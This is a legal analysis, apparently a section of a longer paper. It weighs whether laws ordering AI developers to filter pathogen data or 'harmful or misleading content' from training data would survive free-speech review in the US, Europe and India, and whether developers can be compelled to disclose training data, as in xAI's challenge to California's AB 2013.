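No legislature in the United States, Europe or India appears to have ordered developers to filter dangerous science out of their training data, so this section considers two hypothetical laws. Statute A forbids developers to train general-purpose models on a short official list of pathogen data. Statute B orders them to remove "harmful or misleading content" from their training data. Both carry heavy fines and apply to every developer that offers a model in the country. Statute B would almost certainly fail, while Statute A could survive, depending on how legislators draft it and whether they have tried other measures first.

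### Biosecurity Data Levels

Statute A's list could be based on the framework by Bloomfield and colleagues, which sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The higher the level, the more the data would help an AI model learn dangerous abilities.

| Level | What it covers | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
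| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and drugs | Users with approval for a particular project |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand |

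At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that holds the data. They would send in their code and take out only results that have passed a safety check. Researchers already study English health records this way. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, guessed in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that about 99 percent of biological data would stay at BDL-0. Pannu also guessed that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, though nobody has counted the data or the laboratories.

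Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, which would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, local committees would check those classifications by a fixed deadline, and the Board would review the riskiest experiments. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to a separate body. Pannu expects universities and other institutions to run the secure systems to government standards, because researchers have disliked some government-built systems.

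The framework says governments should be wary of restricting data because free expression is important, and it proposes deadlines and appeals partly to protect civil liberties. It does not test its plan against the First Amendment or any other country's constitution.

Statute A would ban training on BDL-4 data, which makes it broader than their proposal in two ways. First, it could list data already online, whereas Bloomfield said in Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* that the proposal concerns data that "doesn't yet exist". Second, the proposal aims mainly at specialised models that learn from genetic sequences, and Statute A isn't limited to those. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and any developer challenging Statute A would quote her.

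The state could also respond by citing Pannu (2025), who told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that some language models now outperform expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, and that AI agents are making specialised models easier for non-experts to use.

Statute A, though, restricts readers less than the BDL framework does. The framework would stop a virologist from posting her BDL-4 dataset publicly, which would keep readers from receiving information from a willing speaker. Statute A lets her post it and lets anyone download it, but bars developers from training a general-purpose model on it.

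### Accurate information that could kill people

American free speech law has settled rules for incitement and defamation, but not for accurate technical information that could help someone kill many people. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A table of virus mutations doesn't advocate anything, and anyone who misused it would need months in a laboratory. If *Brandenburg* were the only test, the state could hardly ever restrict instructions for making a weapon.

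Courts have not gone that far. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. Similarly, a federal law on instructions for making explosives and weapons of mass destruction covers only people who intend the instructions to be used for a violent crime or know that the recipient intends to use them for one. A developer that trains on virology data has no such intent or knowledge, so neither the case nor the federal law supports Statute A.

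The closest case is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred a political magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the information was already public, but Judge Robert Warren found that some of the key concepts were not. Even where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill it took to recognise the relevant ones and put them together. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industry. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no reason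 why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

A government defending Statute A could use nearly all of that reasoning. A language model can do what Morland did by picking out the relevant facts from thousands of documents and explaining how they fit together. Warren also mentioned a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day produce a similar conflict.

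But *Progressive* is weak authority because it is a preliminary order by one trial judge, and no higher court ruled on it. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. For research on dangerous biology, the government has tended to ask rather than order. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on flu viruses that spread between ferrets. The board reconsidered, and both papers appeared in 2012 with their methods.

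In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a restriction on teaching. An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law makes it a crime to give such organisations training, which it defines as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". The Court accepted by six votes to three that even training in peaceful methods could help the party's violent work. It deferred to the government's view of the facts because judges lack expertise in national security, where officials must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

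Cole (2013), who argued *Holder* for the group, points out that the government had defended the law only as a rule about conduct. The Court unanimously rejected that position and applied a demanding test, but the government still won. A state defending Statute A could therefore lose the argument that training is not speech and still win the case. However, the law in *Holder* covered only work done for, or in coordination with, listed groups and did not restrict independent advocacy, while Statute A applies to models that anyone may use.

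In the most recent major case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Users argued that the ban kept them from receiving information they wanted, and the Court agreed that it burdened their expression. But the Court considered the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans and TikTok could not escape the ban by changing what it showed, so the law had to pass only the intermediate test.

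### Which test an American court would apply

Statute A looks content-based under *TikTok* because it targets data based on what the data describe, and a developer can comply by changing its corpus. The statute would therefore face strict scrutiny if it restricts speech at all.

Judges could also follow *TikTok* and avoid deciding whether training is speech. The Court said it had no clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but fall heavily on people who are expressing themselves, so it assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law. A judge who thought Statute A well drafted might do the same, but would still have to decide which test the statute must pass.

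A challenger would also argue that Statute A is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. In a classic prior restraint, such as an order classifying AI research, officials forbid a publication, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system, which courts accept more readily if it has procedural safeguards. Statute A is probably not a classic prior restraint, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing the listed data. But if developers can apply for exemptions, officials would decide who may train on which data, and a court would expect prompt decisions and a right to appeal.

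Preventing a man-made pandemic would be a compelling interest. Most of the dispute would be over whether banning the data would reduce that threat. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that need more testing, and they note that several models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that their top levels restrict. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would prevent much, because design methods often rely on other, widely available data. The deference in *Holder* would help the state, particularly if it could show that its experts had examined the evidence.

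Statute B would fail almost any version of the test. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements don't lose protection just because they are false. Someone also has to decide what is misleading, and official views change. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, and that April the government recommended face coverings. A developer filtering a corpus in March could have removed pro-mask articles as misleading and would have had to restore them a month later.

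The government used a similar justification in the TikTok case, where one of its stated reasons for the law was a fear that China would covertly manipulate what Americans saw. According to The Daily Signal, Justice Gorsuch praised the Court for not endorsing that reason, though he thought the law would have passed even strict scrutiny because of TikTok's data collection.

### Less restrictive means

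In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court blocked a law against online pornography because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well than the law. A state defending Statute A would likewise have to explain why other safeguards are not enough.

Run-time safeguards, the obvious alternative to filtering, are less restrictive because a developer can lift them for a vetted scientist. But they do little once the developer releases a model's weights. That is a good reason to require filtering for open-weight models, but a much weaker one for a chatbot that stays on a company's servers, so a version of Statute A limited to open weights would be easier to defend.

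The state could also control access to the most dangerous tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme to sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest tools, but users of the riskiest would have to describe their project and have an institution oversee their work. The developer would host the riskiest models instead of releasing them, so it could monitor how people use them. But the author, an academic, doubts that university laboratories will adopt this system, because promotion committees reward scientists for releasing software openly.

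The third alternative, checking DNA orders, would regulate no speech. Someone who designs a virus on a computer usually has to order DNA from a company to build it, and the company can check both the customer and the sequence. Pannu told Congress that more than 30 leading suppliers had promised to do so voluntarily. A federal framework covered buyers with federal funding. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but it had still not been issued that December. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that existing US frameworks do not bind all private suppliers.

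That gap could hurt Statute A more than any argument about the nature of speech. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people away from abortion clinic entrances, partly because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive measures first. A judge might likewise ask why Congress restricted what models learn before requiring every DNA supplier to check orders for dangerous sequences.

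The state's best reply is that it needs several layers of defence because each one can fail. Pannu reports that AI models can already design genetic sequences that get past screening software. In her testimony, she supports both mandatory screening and data controls, rather than treating one as a substitute for the other.

Statute A also has two gaps. It doesn't cover specialised models, which worry its experts most, and anyone can still download listed data that are already online and add them to an open-weight model. A challenger would argue that the law burdens ordinary developers while the people it is meant to stop get around it. The state could close the first gap by covering specialised models, but it could close the second only by restricting the data themselves, which would bring the law much closer to *Progressive*.

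### Data the state owns or pays for

The American government has much more freedom with its own data. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court repeated that the Constitution does not create a general right to government information, so an agency may withhold a pathogen dataset its own scientists produced.

The government can also choose who gets its data. In 1999 the Court rejected a broad challenge to a California law that released arrested people's addresses to journalists and scholars but not to businesses that wanted to sell those people something. The Court saw the law as a limit on access to the state's own files. On that reasoning, an agency could give BDL-4 data to vetted virologists and refuse AI developers, without the problems Statute A has.

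Taking down data that are already public is harder to defend in court. Hoffman (2026), in an article on the removal and suppression of federal information, considers possible challenges under the First Amendment, statutes on federal records, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions by agencies. Removal may also achieve little. Judd (2026) explains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern who may possess them but don't cover their genetic sequences, many of which anyone can download from the government's GenBank database.

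The government can also attach conditions to research grants. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss grant conditions from the National Institutes of Health and a mandatory regime. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept these conditions as a stopgap but prefer a law that covers everyone, because much of the work with biological models happens outside government-funded institutions.

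A grant condition requiring scientists to keep BDL-4 data from an NIH project in a secure system would probably be lawful under *Rust*, because it covers only work the government pays for. A condition that also covered the laboratory's privately funded data would be much more likely to be struck down under the 2013 decision on HIV grants.

Even a condition limited to the funded project can be unconstitutional. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington struck down an NIH contract clause that let officials stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary findings about an artificial heart. The clause covered findings that might have adverse effects on the public, a standard the judge thought impossibly vague. A condition that named specific types of pathogen data would be much clearer. It would also be more likely to survive if scientists could still publish their conclusions and only the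 underlying dataset had to stay in the secure system.

### The two statutes in Europe

Under Article 10(2), a European government would first have to show that Statute A has an adequate legal basis. Developers can see from a published list exactly what they may not use, so the statute should meet the foreseeability requirement if a court can review what goes on the list. Preventing biological attacks is plainly a permitted aim.

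The state has a better precedent on necessity in European human rights law than in American law. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. It gave great weight to how closely Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, and said that the main question was not whether a less restrictive rule was possible. A government would be in a strong position if it had held hearings, consulted virologists and explained why run-time safeguards were not enough for open-weight models, but not if it had copied the list from another country without debate.

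Statute A's weak fit with specialised models would matter here too, but probably less. The burden on users is small, because few people ask a chatbot for tables of virus measurements and the statute leaves the data available. A developer would be more likely to challenge the statute than a curious user, who might not qualify as a victim.

Statute B would probably fail at the first step, because nobody could predict what "harmful or misleading" covers. If national courts gave the phrase a narrower meaning, the state would still have to overcome *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998). A Swiss scientist had written that food cooked in microwave ovens was dangerous, and the manufacturers' trade association got a court order forbidding him to repeat it. The European court found a violation. It said his being in the minority hardly mattered, because certainty is unlikely in such a field. An order to delete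 his paper from every training corpus would be less severe than silencing him, but it would also rest on an official judgment about which science is right.

The state could save part of Statute B by listing narrow categories, such as incitement to violence, that European law already lets it restrict.

### The two statutes in India

The Indian government would have to defend Statute A as protecting the security of the state or public order, because Article 19(2) does not list public safety or health as grounds for restricting speech. This would be easier the more closely the statute focused on weapons. A preamble about preventing biological attacks would help, whereas one about "safe and trustworthy AI" would invite the objection that neither safety nor trustworthiness is a listed ground.

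The state would then have to show that the data are closely enough connected to an attack. Restricting BDL-4 data is easier to defend than restricting ordinary virology because BDL-4 covers only changes that make a virus more dangerous than natural strains. India's 2005 statute on weapons of mass destruction is also a useful model. It restricts the transfer of technology, including information, but exempts information in the public domain. If Statute A covered data that anyone can already download, a court would probably ask why Parliament had abandoned that limit.

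Indian courts applying the proportionality test would face the same question about run-time safeguards as US courts, though no Indian court appears to have considered such technical alternatives.

Statute B closely resembles a rule that an Indian court has already rejected. In 2023 the central government gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit that could label online posts about its own business "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that kept such posts up risked losing their legal immunity. The comedian and political satirist Kunal Kamra challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed with each other, and in September 2024 a third decided the case against the government. He found the words too vague and thought they went beyond the permitted grounds for restricting speech. Statute B uses one of the same words and adds "harmful", which is even vaguer.

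### Likely results

| Where | Statute A | Confidence | Statute B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if training is speech | Could go either way | Low | Would fail | High |
| United States, if training is not speech | Would survive | Fairly high | Would probably fail for vagueness | Moderate |
| Europe | Would probably survive | Moderate | Would fail for lack of a clear legal basis | Fairly high |
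| India | Somewhat more likely to survive than fail | Low | Would fail | High |

Across both American possibilities, Statute A has perhaps a slightly better than even chance of surviving. Its chances would rise if Congress first required DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and fall if the list grew to include ordinary virology papers.

### Drafting a stronger Statute A

A legislature could not simply copy the BDL definitions. Each controlled level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise in older research rules because it leaves too much to individual judgment. They want technical documents to define the levels by objective categories, such as named virus families, types of experiment and amounts of data.

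Statute A would be better still if it listed individual datasets by catalogue number or digital fingerprint. A developer could then check its corpus against the list and delete the matches without using a classifier that also removes harmless chemistry. The list would miss some copies in other formats, but if the statute covered any text that conveys the same information, developers would probably discard whole papers to be safe, as the bookseller in *Smith* might have done. Punishing only developers who knowingly train on listed data would further reduce the incentive to delete too much.

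Experts should draw up the list of data to leave out, and the statute should require them to give reasons. This would help in court, because judges defer more readily to a documented scientific judgment than to a minister's preference. Pannu told Congress that no government-backed panel had yet advised developers on which data to exclude.

Attackers could use a published list of the most dangerous datasets, with the reasons for each entry, to decide where to look. The board could publish its criteria and a general explanation for each entry, and let a judge see the rest in private. A completely secret list would be hard to defend in Europe or India, and developers could hardly comply with it.

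Vetted researchers need an exemption that works in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Under Statute A, an approved laboratory could train a model inside a secure system and keep the weights there. The law could treat an application as granted if officials missed a fixed deadline. That would be risky for the most dangerous data, so a right to go straight to a judge may be better.

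The law would need a separate exception for outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this would be hardest when it mattered most. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide within days, before anyone knew how important the virus was. The law could avoid some of the delay by suspending the restrictions automatically when health authorities report a new human virus, and letting the board restore them later.

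The statute should also expire unless the legislature renews it, and the board should review the list often. Pannu suggests reviewing a related list of dangerous AI capabilities at least every six months. Courts treat temporary restrictions more leniently, as the EU's General Court did with the ban on RT. But a model trained while a dataset was on the list will still lack that data after the board removes the dataset from the list, so the statute could require the board to finish each review before developers begin their next major training runs.

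## Whether developers can be made to disclose what they filtered

The right to receive information doesn't let users make a developer restore filtered documents. It also doesn't let them make an unwilling developer disclose what it removed, because the right requires a willing speaker. But legislatures often require companies to publish facts about their products, and California requires developers to describe their training data. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has asked a federal appeals court to block that law, and the court had not ruled by November 28, 2026.

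### When the state can make a company state a fact

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so a law that dictates what someone must say normally faces strict scrutiny. Commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale, gets less protection. The Supreme Court protects it mainly for the sake of customers, as when it struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices.

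In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that promoted electricity use and set the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech. The state must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

*Zauderer* (1985) set an easier test for some disclosure requirements. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. It reasoned that he had little interest in withholding it, and that adding a sentence restricts speech less than banning the advertisement. Under this test, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and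 Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test.

Judges disagree about when to apply the lenient First Amendment test for laws that require businesses to disclose facts. A minority would use it only for disclosures that correct misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit has applied it more broadly, and in 2019 left in place a local rule that made shops warn customers about carrying a mobile phone in a pocket.

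In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court gave more weight to the requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial". California had told licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since used the decision in disputes that have little to do with politics. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite a required cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate, which failed because scientists disagreed about the risk.

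*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest precedent for filtering, because it concerned a law about what companies remove. The California law required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement under strict scrutiny. It accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but thought reporting on the state's categories would make companies reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

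Courts can also reject a disclosure duty because it is too burdensome. Florida once required platforms to give a detailed reason for every post they removed. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit thought this was too burdensome, though it accepted more general disclosures. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside in *Moody* on other grounds. Explaining every document missing from a corpus would be far more burdensome. Reflection AI, for example, dropped about 148 billion web pages just because their text repeated that of other pages.

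### What AB 2013 requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (software-generated) data. The ninth topic is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.

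The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Small developers and open-weight models get no general exemption (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition statute.

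### xAI's claims

xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. It set out much of the same argument in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in a related case about drug prices. The company says a summary of training data proposes no sale, and that a state can't call speech commercial when the company would otherwise say nothing at all. It therefore wants strict scrutiny.

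xAI also sees no limit to California's reasoning. It argues that if a customer's interest is enough to justify disclosure, a state could demand almost anything a company knows about its own business, such as how Rolex decides who may buy a watch or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work.

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that publishing a trade secret after promising to keep it confidential can count as such a taking. xAI calls its choice of data its "secret sauce" and says that revealing a secret destroys its whole value. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the claim is somewhat stronger because the law also covers models released before it was passed. He also notes that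 OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their data without suing, and that OpenAI's is especially general. If California accepts summaries like that, xAI will have trouble identifying a secret that the law forces it to reveal.

### Judge Bernal's order

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues. He held that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. He found nothing in the statute to support xAI's accusation that California was trying to influence what its models say by targeting their training data. He wrote that a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific information, and that there is "nothing political" about that.

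He disagreed with California's supporters about which test applied, however. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* too rarely outside misleading advertising for him to rely on it, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every customer. But he added that later evidence might show that they help very little or that the law requires more than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

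Bernal accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were more sensitive than its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also thought the law was probably clear enough, since its list of topics explains what a high-level summary is.

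### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. In July several groups filed briefs on the state's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to a list of ingredients on food. It argues that *Zauderer* should apply, and that a company's preference for silence can't settle the matter, because no food producer wants to advertise its saturated fat.

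The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the state, also supports California here. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the Institute favours a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about commercial products, at least where the burden on the company's own speech is not excessive. This is close to the readers' argument for a right to receive information, except that a statute now imposes the duty to speak. In another brief, reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers said nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data.

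Three judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, raised the same worry as an appeals court judge in a 2014 case about meat labels. He wrote that on a broad view there would be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose".

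The Ninth Circuit will rule only on temporary relief. Bernal has paused the main case, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

Bernal relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to explain price increases. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on June 22, 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), who works for a legal foundation that opposes the Oregon law, says in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it does this. If the Court narrows what counts as commercial speech, California's AB 2013 could face strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that older Ninth Circuit rulings would still support that law, though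 they would be of little use if the Supreme Court rejected their reasoning too.

The other dispute concerns two California climate disclosure laws for large companies, on which the Ninth Circuit ruled on November 9. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California may require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It probably may not require them to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. A list of a developer's own datasets looks more like a report of a company's own emissions, while an account of the dangers the developer hoped to avoid by filtering looks more like a risk report, so requiring one would be harder to defend.

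### Would the summaries reveal a filter?

AB 2013 mainly requires developers to disclose what went into a model. Only the topic about cleaning covers what they took out, and it requires little detail. A company that had removed every paper on nerve agents could probably comply by writing that it had "filtered the data for quality and safety". A pharmacologist who wanted to know why the model was vague about antidotes would learn almost nothing from that. A developer might even argue that a page it rejected was never part of a dataset "used" in development, though the word "cleaning" makes that a strained reading.

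xAI objects to stating the purpose of its cleaning at all. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that "there is no controversy around why developers clean data". This is true of duplicates and garbled pages, but much less true of the filters that users are likely to complain about. A law that made TildeOpen's makers defend their topic filter for Russian pages in public would start to resemble the one in *X Corp.*

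The European Union makes developers disclose more about their sources and slightly more about their filtering. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they took the most text from. They must also describe in general terms how they kept out content illegal under EU law. Other information about data processing is optional, so OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra can mention "safety filtering" without naming any subject the company filtered.

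| What a user might ask | AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the text come from? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with the largest web domains |
| Did the developer remove illegal content, and how? | Only as part of "cleaning" | Yes, in general terms |
| Did it remove lawful text for safety reasons? | Only as part of "cleaning" | Optional |
| Which subjects did it remove, and how much text? | No | No |

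European regulators can find out much more than the public can. Under a separate part of the AI Act, providers must keep technical documents that describe how they curated their data, and the Act gives "cleaning, filtering" as examples. They must give these documents to the Commission's AI Office if it asks, but the Act doesn't require them to show the documents to users. Open-weight models are exempt from these duties unless they are among the most capable.

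### A law that asks what is missing

A legislature concerned about gaps left by filtering could require each developer to state whether it had removed lawful documents because of their subject, which broad subjects it had removed, what share of the corpus this was, and whether it had measured how many harmless documents the filter caught. O'Brien and colleagues could answer all of this in two sentences, though they would have to say that they had not measured how many harmless documents their filter caught.

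American courts should find such a law easier to accept than any rule about the contents of a corpus, because it would require developers to disclose facts about their own product without changing what the corpus contains. Bernal's remark about medical and scientific information applies better to such a law than to AB 2013. But a statute that required developers to report how much "misinformation" or "extremism" they had removed would repeat the mistake in *X Corp.* It would be safer to let developers describe the subjects in their own words, even if some descriptions were vague.

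The option of requiring disclosure also weakens the case for stronger laws. A state that wanted to force developers to train on "all lawful viewpoints" would have to explain why it had not first tried telling users what developers had filtered out.

Disclosure is a modest remedy. If every developer has filtered the same subject, it doesn't help someone who wants a model that covers that subject. And a user who receives a fluent but false answer is unlikely to have read a summary on the company's website. A notice inside the chatbot would reach her, like the one ChatGPT shows when ANI is the only source. But a law requiring such notices would make developers include the state's words in the answers themselves, and the more often the notices appeared, the more easily a developer could argue that they were burdensome.

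Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than in xAI's case. Popular AI reports xAI's argument that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. They would learn much less from a list of subjects that a developer filtered out. The exact threshold and the classifier's design may be valuable, but users don't need either. California's other main AI transparency law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve that AB 2013 lacks. However, a company could redact the very subjects a user wanted to know about.

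The danger of disclosing what was filtered depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Nobody can build a weapon from OpenAI's statement about its gpt-oss filter, but a list of the deleted papers would guide attackers, as would a published list of datasets under Statute A. Publishing the classifier would be nearly as bad, since anyone could use it to find dangerous papers. It would be sensible to give the public the subjects and percentages and show the rest only to a regulator or a vetted auditor, though users would then have to trust the auditor.

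The objection about pressure is harder to answer. Bernal saw no plan in the text of AB 2013 to steer models, and pointed out that the talk of biased data came from a trade union group that supported the bill. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology itself quotes a state Senate committee analysis that lists helping to "identify and mitigate biases" among the law's benefits. The group also wants the public to know whether developers curate their data to prevent suicidal thoughts in users. People who ask for such information usually hope that having to publish it will change what companies do.

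Customers are entitled to apply that pressure, and officials may criticise a company's choices too. But an official could also use the summaries to pick a target. The attorney general in the earlier example, who wanted material on abortion pills out of the next model, would know from them which developers had kept it. His threat would be as unconstitutional as before, but easier to make. Dated summaries would also give users evidence they now lack. If abortion pills first appeared among a developer's filtered subjects two months after his letter, a user could at least show when the filtering began and that the attorney general's demand came first.
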